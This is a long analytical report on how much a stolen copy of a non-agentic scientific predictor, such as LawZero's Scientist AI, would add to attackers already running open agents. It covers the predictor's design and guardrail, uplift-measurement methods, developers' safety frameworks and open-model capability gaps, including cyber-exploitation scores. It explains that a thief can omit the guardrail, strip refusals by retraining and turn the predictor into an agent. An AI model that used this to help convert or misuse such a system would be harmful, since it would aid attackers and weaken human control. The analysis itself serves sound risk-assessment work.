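# What a stolen scientific predictor turned into an agent would add to existing open agents

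## What is a scientific predictor, and what would a thief hold?

A scientific predictor is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that estimates the probability that statements about the world are true and has no goals of its own. The main example is Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed it as a safer alternative to AI agents, which are systems that observe their surroundings and act on them to achieve goals. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, now develops the design. Although the predictor has no goals, a thief with harmful ones could try to build an agent around it. Capable agents are already free to download, so the theft matters only to the extent that it adds to what they can do.

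This report considers a group that obtains a copy of a scientific predictor's weights and already runs open agents on its own computers. Weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model without its developer's knowledge and train it further. Some developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

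A language model by itself only produces text. To use it for work, people add a scaffold, which is software that gives the model inputs, runs its tools, such as a web browser, and determines what happens to its outputs. An open agent is an open-weight model that plans and uses tools over many steps, together with the software that runs it.

Most simply, the group could ask its stolen copy questions. It could also use a scaffold or further training to make the predictor itself choose and carry out actions, which this report calls a converted predictor. Or it could let an open agent act and have the predictor judge what the agent proposes, which this report calls a paired system. Nobody has published an experiment that measures what any of these would add.

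### The Predictor and the Explainer

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. The core of the design is a neural network called the Predictor, written Q. Q takes a context x and a statement y and returns a single number, Q(y | x), the estimated probability that y is true given x. The statement must be either true or false, like "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030". "Hello!" is therefore not a valid statement, although a statement that a certain person said hello is.

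The number that Q should return comes from Bayes' rule. The starting point is a prior, P₀, which spreads probability over all the causal theories that words, mathematics or code can express and gives shorter theories more weight. Conditioning that prior on a fixed dataset Dₙ of n observations gives the posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Theories that explain the data well gain weight, and the posterior answer to a query is the weighted average of all the theories' answers. If two theories fit the data equally well and are equally short, and one puts the chance of some harm at 90% and the other at 10%, the posterior answer is 50%. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that ordinary training can settle on either theory and give its number with unwarranted confidence. Nobody can compute the exact posterior over so many theories, so training moves Q as close to it as the available computing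 power allows.

Most text records what people said for their own purposes, so a model that learns to continue it learns to imitate those people, including their goals. The 2026 design therefore first sorts every record in the data into one of two kinds, a step Bengio and colleagues call contextualization. Direct measurements, program outputs and proven statements count as facts. The design treats everything else as a communication act, a record that a named source made a claim at a certain time. For example, it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website described the Earth as accelerating upward, even if the claim is false. Whether the claim is true is a separate, hidden variable whose probability Q has to estimate.

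For harder questions, a second trained model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements that may bear on the query, much as a mathematician might sketch a proof before judging a conjecture. Q assigns all the probabilities, including those of the proposed statements, and the system averages over several sets of statements to reach its answer. Q can also answer in a single pass without the Explainer, but Bengio and colleagues expect that such answers may be incoherent and brittle on unfamiliar questions. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, calls Q the estimator and the Explainer the generator.

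The 2026 paper uses "honest" for a Predictor whose answers are calibrated and do not depend on their possible effects. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so claims given a 70% probability come true 70% of the time. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or a poor prior. Calibration is so far a design aim and has not been measured. The argument for accuracy applies in the limit of ample data and computing power, and it assumes that Q converges to the posterior on the questions users will actually ask.

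### The scaffold and the guardrail

Q returns probabilities and does nothing else. A scaffold decides which of them leave the system, and it can also run searches and other tools. Part of its work is the guardrail, a check outside Q's weights. The developers first specify a harmful event, H. For each query, the guardrail then compares two estimates of the probability of H, both of them from a Scientist AI Predictor: one on the supposition that the system releases its answer q, the other on the supposition that it withholds the answer. The comparison uses log-odds, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The guardrail withholds the answer when

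logit Q(H | c, release q) − logit Q(H | c, withhold) ≥ α

where c is the context of use and α is a threshold that the developers choose.

For rare harms, this rule depends on the ratio by which a release raises the risk. A release that doubles the chance of H from 1% to 2% adds about 0.70 to the log-odds, and one that doubles it from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 adds about 0.69. With α at 0.5 (an illustrative figure, since Bengio and colleagues set no value), the guardrail would stop both. Many answers that each pass the check could still add up to something harmful, so a second threshold, A_safe, sets how much added risk is acceptable over a whole deployment. The developers would have to show separately that the checks on single answers keep the total below it.

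### Three pillars of agency

The claim that such a system is not an agent relies on an account that divides agency into three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it because it selects moves that lead to wins over those that lead to losses. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Fornasiere and colleagues contrast a weighing scale, which can only display a number, with a language model that can access the internet, send emails and execute code.

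Scientist AI limits goal-directedness and affordances but not intelligence, which its developers want to maximize. To limit goal-directedness, training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that no part of it may reward or select a Predictor for what happens in the world after someone uses its answers. This excludes the usual form of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earned a reward. Affordances are limited mostly by restricting the output. Q can only return a probability, and it keeps no memory between queries. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that removing one of these three pillars would be enough to prevent most ways of losing control of an AI system, and they limited two for redundancy.

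That reasoning addresses a system that develops aims by itself, but a thief already has aims and can supply tools. The 2025 paper makes the same point about a plain language model, which is not goal-directed as a predictor of text but can work towards a goal once a scaffold writes that goal into its input. The restriction on Q's affordances depends on what surrounds Q, so it ends when someone else controls those surroundings. The lack of goal-directedness is a property of the weights, so a stolen copy keeps it, but it gives no protection against a goal that comes from outside. This does not establish how competently Q would then act.

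### What theft removes

| Part of the system | What it is | Position after a theft of Q's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor (Q) | Trained weights | The thief holds it, with whatever knowledge and calibration training gave it |
| Explainer | A second trained model | The thief holds it only if the theft includes it |
| Guardrail | A rule in the scaffold that acts on estimates of harm | The thief can leave it out |
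| Scaffold | Code | The thief can write another |
| Contextualization software | The process that prepares documents for Q | The thief lacks it unless the theft includes it, and needs a substitute to give Q new documents in the expected form |

Q can produce the guardrail's estimates of harm, so a stolen copy of its weights could too. The instruction to withhold an answer is in the scaffold, and Q by itself has no output that means "no answer". Developers of ordinary chat models usually train refusals into the weights, so copies of those models also refuse, although further training sometimes removes the refusals. If LawZero builds Q as the 2026 paper describes, a stolen copy would contain no refusals.

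Bengio and colleagues do not intend to deploy the raw Predictor, because doing so "could lead to misuse". Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect that LawZero will have to restrict access to the system, although they are optimistic about a public interface where users could ask only about facts, in the form that contextualization reserves for them, and could not ask how an agent would behave. Another copy of Scientist AI would filter out queries that break these rules or are likely to cause significant harm. All these controls apply to an interface, so they would not restrict a group that runs the weights on its own machines.

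The 2025 paper describes two forms of misuse. A user could apply the system's theories and inferences directly, for instance in work on weapons or mass manipulation. A user could also turn the system into an agent, on purpose or by accident. Bengio and colleagues warn that bad actors might do this for military or economic ends, and that humans could lose control as a result. They propose addressing these dangers with guardrails, security around the system, and law. Only law still protects against misuse of a stolen copy, because the security has already failed and the thief can choose not to use the guardrails.

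Nor does the mathematical safety result of 2026 cover the stolen copy. The theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Q ≤ C_bad × R_shell

Here R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group of Predictors with about the same error on the training objective. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise the share in any such group. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small, because a Predictor that caused serious harm would have to underestimate risk in a coordinated way across many queries, and nothing in the training pushes towards that pattern. They concede that nobody can compute either quantity directly.

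In this theorem, a Predictor is "dangerous" only if deploying it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a thief who runs Q without the guardrail. The scope statement also excludes deliberate misuse of an honest Predictor, adversarial queries, and the safety of agentic scaffolds built on Q. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement for a general audience, also excludes deliberate misuse and agentic systems, and lists agentic extensions as a direction of LawZero's current research. If the thief then trained Q with rewards for results in the world, that training would break consequence invariance, and the argument against hidden goals would no longer apply either.

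The safety argument relies mostly on the Predictor's honesty, but honesty gives no protection if the Predictor is stolen. An honest Predictor would be as accurate for a thief as for a medical researcher.

### How far LawZero has built the design

Public documents describe a design and some research towards it, but not a finished Predictor. The rest of the design depends on contextualization, for which the 2026 paper gives requirements but no complete algorithm. The paper also leaves empirical tests of its main assumptions to future work. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had tried the relevant methods of approximating a posterior only on specialised theories, short enough for a network much smaller than the leading AI models to generate. They also acknowledged that researchers had not yet shown that these methods scale up.

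Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. On 27 July 2026 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chipmaker NVIDIA for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. In late November 2026 LawZero's *Research* page listed three papers: the 2025 proposal, the non-technical overview, and an experiment on whether existing open-weight models can detect disturbances to their own internal activations. None presents a trained Scientist AI. LawZero may have undisclosed prototypes, but judging by the public record, the hypothetical theft would involve a future system.

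What a thief would get also depends on which version LawZero builds first. The 2025 plan has parallel short-term and long-term tracks. On the short-term track, developers fine-tune an existing frontier model (train it a little further) so that it generates explanatory hypotheses and can work as a guardrail for other systems. On the long-term track, they train a Predictor from scratch towards the Bayesian posterior, without starting from a pre-trained language model, according to the 2026 paper. A guardrail stolen from the short-term track would be built on a model that had learned to imitate people and perhaps to work as an agent, and some of that ability could well survive the fine-tuning. A Predictor from the long-term track would have had no training as an agent, so a thief who wanted it to act would have to add more of that ability.

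## Uplift compared with what?

Whichever version of the predictor a group steals, its gain is measured as marginal uplift, the increase in its chance of success over what it could achieve without the theft. The tools, models and people it would have anyway are the baseline. The same stolen weights can give a large uplift over one baseline and almost none over another, so an uplift figure means little without a stated baseline.

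### Six steps for judging marginal risk

The usual method comes from a debate about whether developers should publish their models' weights. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for judging how much risk open-weight models add, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that none of the six was enough by itself to show that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong.

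An analysis starts by identifying the threat, which means naming the misuse, the likely attackers, their resources and how they would proceed. "A group that runs open agents and has stolen a predictor" is therefore an incomplete description. Kapoor and colleagues complain that researchers often treat cybersecurity as one threat, although finding flaws in software and writing malware need separate analyses. A predictor with extensive knowledge of biology might help a small group trying to make a biological weapon but do little for a gang that breaks into company networks. The analysis also needs to cover a suitable period. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a twelve-month window would fit the business calendar but would miss a weapons effort that takes several years.

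The next two steps describe the existing risk and the existing defences, both without the new technology. In 2024 this meant a world without open models. For a stolen predictor it means a world in which anyone can download an open agent, so the baseline includes the harm that such agents already make possible. Defences such as spam filters, software patches and criminal law still count after a theft, because they work in much the same way whichever model the attacker used, but the predictor's own guardrail does not, because the thief can leave it out.

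The fourth step is to look for evidence of marginal risk. A language model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk, and email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws, because attackers and defenders had long used such tools. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models let amateurs easily produce pictures of a specific person and plausible defences were weak. The finding about software concerned the models of early 2024 and does not carry over to current agents. There is no direct evidence for a stolen predictor, since nobody has published a trained Scientist AI, so this step has to rely on related systems or on argument.

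The fifth step is to estimate how easily people could defend against the new risk, perhaps with the same technology. After a theft, the developer still has its own copy of the predictor and could, for example, use it to estimate which software flaws attackers are likely to exploit and warn the software's maintainers.

The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions, of which this theft has many. Someone must finish the predictor, and it must be accurate on the questions an attacker would ask, which may be very different from those its developers tested. The group needs enough hardware to run it. The comparison also requires an assumption about how good open agents will be by then.

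### What changes when one group steals the model

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can get them, users can modify them more freely, users can run them on their own hardware, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer cannot easily monitor their use. A thief gains all of these except wider access. A theft is therefore almost the same as a public release for the group that holds the weights, but very different for everyone else.

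The number of attackers is the most obvious difference. If attempts are alike and independent of one another, then

expected extra successes = number of attempts × uplift per attempt

An uplift of 7 percentage points adds an average of 0.07 successes if one group makes one attempt, and 7 if a hundred groups make one each. A study that measures only the uplift per attempt would report the same figure in both cases. In practice the attempts would differ, because a group able to steal well-protected weights probably has more skill and money than the average person who downloads an open agent.

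A public release also gives the weights to defenders and researchers, whereas a theft leaves them with whatever access the developer allows. This makes the fifth step less favourable for a theft than for a release, after which many people are free to build defences on the model. The difference lasts only as long as the thief keeps the weights private, since selling or publishing them would turn the theft into a release. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA 1, which Meta released in March 2023 with restrictions on who could use it, as an example of how hard such restrictions are to enforce.

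Kapoor and colleagues say that their framework does not weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, so it is not enough by itself to decide whether to release one. This matters less for a theft, which has few public benefits. They also say that the framework does not cover unforeseen risks. That limit applies equally to a theft, because attackers might find a use for calibrated probabilities that no analyst had listed as a threat.

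### Theft uplift and conversion uplift

Two quantities help separate the effects of a stolen predictor. Each is the difference between two chances of success for the same group attempting the same attack with the same time and money.

Theft uplift = the chance with the best use of the predictor plus all open tools − the chance with open tools alone

Conversion uplift = the chance with the best use in which the predictor guides actions − the chance when a person only puts questions to it while using open tools

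The predictor guides actions in both a converted predictor and a paired system. Theft uplift is what the group gains from having the weights at all, and conversion uplift is what it gains from using the predictor for more than answering questions.

Suppose that a group has the following chances of carrying out a certain attack. The numbers are invented.

| What the group uses | Chance of success | Difference from the open agent alone |
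|---|---|---|
| Open agent alone | 10% | 0 |
| Open agent, and a person who questions the predictor | 14% | +4 points |
| Converted predictor alone | 8% | −2 points |
| Paired system | 17% | +7 points |

The group's best option is to pair the converted predictor with the open agent, so the theft uplift is 17 − 10 = 7 points. A person typing questions to the predictor already gets 4 of those points without conversion, so the conversion uplift is 17 − 14 = 3 points. An evaluator who only tested the converted predictor against the open agent would find it 2 points worse and might conclude that the theft was harmless.

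The split matters to a developer deciding how to protect the predictor. In this example, perfectly preventing the predictor from guiding actions would remove 3 of the 7 points, while keeping the weights secure would remove all 7. The conversion uplift would be negative if questioning the predictor gave 18% and the paired system still gave 17%. The group would then do better to just ask questions, so the theft uplift would be 8 points and the conversion uplift −1. Theft uplift cannot fall below zero if the group can ignore the predictor and knows when to do so. A real group may not know, and might waste months converting the predictor and end up with less than it had, so the definition gives an upper limit on what the theft would add in practice.

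The invented numbers assume that two systems can do better together than either alone, an idea with some general support. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) warns that tests of single models may understate the risk from models that interact. It cites a 2024 experiment by Mangal and colleagues in which a coalition of open models outperformed single fine-tuned models on various tasks. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that people could use two models with slightly different abilities in more harmful ways than either model alone. Neither source concerns a predictor paired with an agent. They give a reason to test that combination, but the size of any gain is unknown.

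### Choosing the baseline

The example used an open agent as its baseline, but studies of AI misuse have used several others. Raman and colleagues report that human-uplift studies, which compare people who have a model with people who do not, usually use internet search as the baseline for biological and cyber risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a similar approach to building risk models, in which analysts first estimate the risk without language models, from historical frequencies, past cases and expert review, and then estimate how much the models add. Such a baseline changes slowly, so results from different years are roughly comparable. For a theft, however, using this baseline attributes to the predictor help that anyone can download. If the group's chance with internet search alone were 3%, the paired system's 17% would look like an uplift of 14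 points, but half of that would come from the open agent.

Open agents as released would be closer to the group's real position, but many refuse harmful requests. If refusals cut the open agent's chance from 10% to 7%, the theft would seem to add 10 points. Three of those points would come from escaping the refusals, which the group could do without stealing anything. Raman and colleagues judged in February 2025 that users could get round virtually all model safeguards or reverse them by further training. A group able to retrain a stolen predictor as an agent could very probably retrain an open agent too. The right baseline for such a group is therefore an open agent with its safeguards removed. A less skilled group might depend on agents as released, in which case 10 points could be the right figure.

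Closed models' contribution to the baseline is harder to judge. Their developers can watch for misuse, restrict accounts and withdraw a model, but Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that closed access is safe, because its safeguards also fail. An analyst should count whatever help the group could actually get despite those safeguards. Raman and colleagues note that a developer can quickly make a closed model unavailable, but nobody can recall open weights. Almost any fall in the baseline over time would therefore come from the closed models in it.

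The predictor may be one of these closed models. If LawZero opens a public interface for factual questions, as Fornasiere and colleagues hope, an attacker could ask the predictor some questions without stealing it. Some of the 4 points in the example would then count toward the baseline, and the theft would add only what the interface had filtered out or limited.

An estimate of what a theft adds should include any experts the group can hire, both with and without the stolen predictor. Suppose an expert raises the group's chance of success with open tools to 20%, and adding the predictor raises it to 22%. The theft uplift is then 2 points for a group with the expert and 7 for a group without one. The same rule applies to every other resource the group would have in either case. Williams and colleagues also describe a "human" baseline, where evaluators compare a model's performance on a task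 with a person's. This could show whether a predictor can replace a scientist, but not what a theft adds for a group that employs one.

For this group, the most useful baseline is therefore an open agent with its safeguards removed, plus the closed models and people the group can access. Internet search is worth keeping as a second reference because it changes more slowly, which matters once the baseline starts to rise.

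### Why uplift should be in percentage points

Uplift over a given baseline can be expressed in absolute or relative terms. If the success rate rises from 10% to 17%, the absolute increase is 7 percentage points and the relative increase is 70%. Koessler and colleagues argue for the absolute form, since the same relative increase means far more deaths when the cause is common, like heart attacks, than when it is rare, like shark attacks. A rise from 0.01% to 0.017% is also a 70% increase, but it adds 7 successes per 100,000 attempts.

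The absolute figure is still incomplete without the severity of the harm. If an attack would kill a million people, seven extra successes per 100,000 attempts add an expected 70 deaths per attempt, while a rise of seven percentage points for an attack that would kill a hundred people adds only 7. Koessler and colleagues therefore define a level of risk by both likelihood and severity, and their example of a limit specifies both an amount of economic damage and how many percentage points its probability may rise.

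Log-odds, which the Scientist AI guardrail compares, would be a poor way to report what a theft adds. A rise in success rate from 10% to 17% is about 0.61 in log-odds, and a rise from 0.01% to 0.017% is about 0.53, but the first adds a thousand times as many successes.

### When the baseline keeps rising

Measuring uplift against the latest open agents can hide a serious rise in total risk. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, separate a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which they used. They warn that if developers move towards post-AI baselines, each new model may look safe compared with the last while the total risk grows to an unacceptable level.

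Suppose an attacker's chance of success is 3% with 2023 technology, and each of five later models adds 2 points. A developer who accepts any model that adds less than 3 points would accept all five, and the chance would reach 13%. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) call this a "boiling frog" dynamic in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, and add that companies may strengthen it by comparing themselves with one another. Raman and colleagues consider the danger greatest for open-weight models, and reject the idea that a developer could justify each open release by comparing it with the developer's previous one.

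A stolen predictor could show the same pattern. Suppose that a year later, better open agents have raised the baseline in the earlier example from 10% to 15% and the paired system's success rate from 17% to 18%. The theft uplift has fallen from 7 points to 3, although an attacker with the predictor is more likely to succeed. Someone who saw only the uplift might think the risk had fallen.

The forum discussion *marginal risk is bs* objects more bluntly that the concept justifies unacceptable risk-taking. One contribution considers three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the bad outcome. With two such developers, the chance that at least one causes it is 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and with three it is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%. The third developer therefore adds only 3.2 points, and each of the three can say the same of itself. A small marginal risk may mean that a model is harmless, or that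 the existing risk is already so high that the model can add little to it. Koessler and colleagues raise a related worry that if companies count competitors' expected releases in the baseline, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Other industries use relative rules without obvious trouble. A principle in European transport regulation, often called GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as good overall as existing ones. A new railway system often replaces an old one, so the comparison limits the total risk. A new AI model, however, adds to the models people can already use, and open models stay in circulation. The transport rule also compares safety with an accepted standard. Williams and colleagues remark that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

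A limit on what each model adds can work alongside a limit on the total, so the objection does not require giving up marginal uplift. In the five-model example, a ceiling of 8% on the attacker's overall chance would stop the third model, which adds only 2 points but would bring that chance to 9%. Absolute limits are common elsewhere. Koessler and colleagues cite a US aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for failures that would prevent safe flight and landing. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

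Applying such a ceiling to AI misuse is harder. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk easier to measure than absolute risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances. For similar reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk estimates inform decisions but not determine them. Someone must also choose the ceiling. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk tolerance as the level of risk an organisation is willing to take on, and observes that in AI the choice often falls to the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies and gave every company less than 25% for defining its tolerance.

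Open agents may also pass the ceiling before the predictor exists. If the ceiling is 8% and an open agent is already at 10%, even perfect security for the predictor would not bring the total below the ceiling. Someone would have to strengthen the defences outside the models, and Alaga and Chen recommend that developers prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. The predictor's developer could still use the theft uplift to judge how much its own security was worth. An analyst should report both the 7 points that the theft adds and the 17% that the attacker reaches, because the two figures are useful for different decisions.

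### Competitors' models in developers' safety frameworks

Several leading developers have written the post-AI baseline into their safety frameworks, which commit them to safeguards as their models become more capable. According to Williams and colleagues, thirteen organisations had published such frameworks by October 2025, and at least six of the frameworks allowed or implied some comparison with competitors' models.

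| Developer | Version | How other models could count |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust the safeguards it required if another developer's model had high or critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It could adjust security for a model not meaningfully different in capability from public models with weaker security |
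| Meta | February 2025 | A model reached the "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered uplift over other available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considered uplift over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

These entries describe the frameworks as of October 2025. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so its entry is out of date, and the other companies may have changed their policies too.

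The clauses differ in strength. Microsoft and Amazon described a comparison without saying what would follow from it. Anthropic and OpenAI allowed themselves to reduce safeguards, with conditions. Both gave similar reasons, saying that strict safeguards on one's own model do little to reduce the total risk once another developer has released a similar model without safeguards. Anthropic said that if it reduced safeguards, it would press for regulation in the United States. OpenAI promised to reduce safeguards only if the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully, to acknowledge the change publicly, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

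To use such a clause properly, a company must establish that the other model is as capable as its own, that it has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing the company's own safeguards would make little difference overall. Williams and colleagues found that the frameworks did not explain how companies would do this. Some of these points are easier to establish when the other model is open, because the company can download and test it. Even then, comparing the two models does little to show what they could do in combination.

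Google DeepMind's clause matters most for theft because it concerns security, including the protection of weights. Williams and colleagues also read the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as allowing developers to assess security risks relative to open models. LawZero was not among the thirteen organisations, but a developer of a scientific predictor could reason in the same way. It might find that the converted predictor succeeds in 8% of attempts while the open agent succeeds in 10%, and decide that the weights need no more protection than a free download. In the invented example, theft of those weights would give an attacker an uplift of 7 percentage points. To avoid this mistake, the developer would have to compare what an attacker could do with open tools alone and with those tools plus the predictor.

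## What can openly available agents already do?

In early December 2026, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It led the open models in engineer Sebastian Raschka's tracker, according to Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough further training can undo the safeguards of any downloaded model, so the baseline we compare a stolen predictor against leaves out Kimi's safeguards.

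### The leading open models

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 5 November 2026, as IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* reported. The licence allows people to modify and redistribute the model, with some conditions for large commercial users, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An agent also needs a scaffold, and that is available too. Moonshot published tools for running agents at scale when it released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes.

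Other Chinese developers have released strong open models, including GLM-5.3 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On 13 August, Alibaba opened the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, the first open model in its top "Max" class (吕, 2026, *头部厂商密集更新开源模型，押注下一场AI角力赛道*). Its next Max model, Qwen4-Max, was released on 16 November but is available only through Alibaba's own services (TecAdmin, 2026, *November 2026 AI Models*).

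Two Western companies recently released large open models. Meta launched Muse Spark Open on 15 October and called it the most capable American open-weight model, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026). The French company Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 4 on 29 October, three weeks after offering a preview through its own service. news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports that Mistral claims the highest score of any Western open-weight model on an index by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis, but that its documentation places Chinese open models higher.

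When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, it compared the model with other open models and with three closed ones: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The scores below are percentages from that comparison, as of early November. Moonshot measured many of them itself.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Best of the three closed models |
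|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (work at a computer's command line) | 65.7 | 41.8 | 42.3 | 66.4 (Opus 5.5) |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (the same for scientific work) | 38.1 | 8.1 | 15.7 | 68.1 (Astra) |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 94.2 | 91.7 | 92.2 | 96.1 (Astra) |
| BioMysteryBench (biology problems) | 80.6 | 79.6 | 80.0 | 81.9 (Opus 5.5) |
| ExploitBench (exploiting software flaws) | 74.7 | 54.4 | no score | 100 (Astra) |
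| ExploitGym (exploiting software flaws) | 20.7 | 15.0 | no score | 42.4 (Astra) |

The best open model almost matches the best closed one on general command-line work but scores 30 points lower on the scientific version. Open models also differ a lot from each other, so the baseline depends on which one the group can run. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since released new closed flagship models, all between 9 and 18 November.

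Ordinary users notice much less of a difference. On the website Arena, people choose the better of two answers from anonymous models, and the site converts their votes into Elo ratings. In the week to 22 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1527, and Kimi K3 was the highest open model with 1488, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Under the Elo formula, that 39-point lead means voters prefer the Google model in about 56% of comparisons. Kimi K3.1 Pro had 1482, slightly below its predecessor but within the margin of error. These votes record what people like on everyday requests, so they are a poor guide to the hard tasks that matter for misuse.

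### Measuring the lag

Researchers often express the gap between open and closed models in months. Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months*, from May 2026, is the most cited estimate for general ability. Epoch AI is a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the open model with the highest ECI so far and found the last date when no available model, open or closed, was significantly better. The time since that date is the lag, which averaged four months. The average gap in score was 8 ECI points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

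The "not significantly better" condition shortens the lag. Kimi K2.6, an open model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 when it came out in November 2025, so on the scores alone Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. But the scores are uncertain, with Epoch giving a range of about 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6 and about 151 to 161 for Gemini 3 Pro. If the difference is not significant, Epoch's method treats Kimi K2.6 as having caught up with Gemini 3 Pro and counts the lag from a later date.

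Raschka's tracker measures the gap differently, using a fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index because the company's main index changes too often for comparisons over several years. For each open model, he takes the day its weights came out and looks back for a publicly available closed model that had already scored as high. Most major open models were two to six months behind on their release day. DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.

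An open model's lag behind closed models is smallest on the day it is released. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 337 by the start of September. No open model had beaten that score by 3 December, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5.2, had reached 368. Epoch's daily average includes these waits between releases. The average is more useful than the release-day lag for a group planning an attack, because the group would use whatever open model was available at the time.

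Both estimates may be too low, because they rely largely on public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied fully to Epoch's estimate, four months would become nearly eight. But private tests may overstate the gap, according to the same analysis, because the people who run them often use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can make a model look worse than it is. A group that ran the weights well on its own machines would avoid this problem.

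### Cyber skills

Governments have tested open models most thoroughly on cyber skills. In July 2026 AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, published its first analysis of how far open models trail closed ones at cyber tasks. The strongest open model it tested was GLM-5.2, released in June. AISI used narrow tasks, which test particular skills, and cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to complete a longer attack. On the narrow tasks GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months before it, in February 2026. On the ranges it only matched Claude Opus 4.5, released seven months before it, in November 2025. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of 6 to 10 months.

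An open model can be only a short time behind closed models and still be much less capable. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before those jumps. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in its own evaluation that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

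The lag has not shrunk steadily since. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate in which the newer GLM-5.3, the best open model on a cyber version of the ECI, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. This suggests that open models trail by more on cyber tasks than on general ones. It does not show that the gap widened after July, because the two organisations used different tests.

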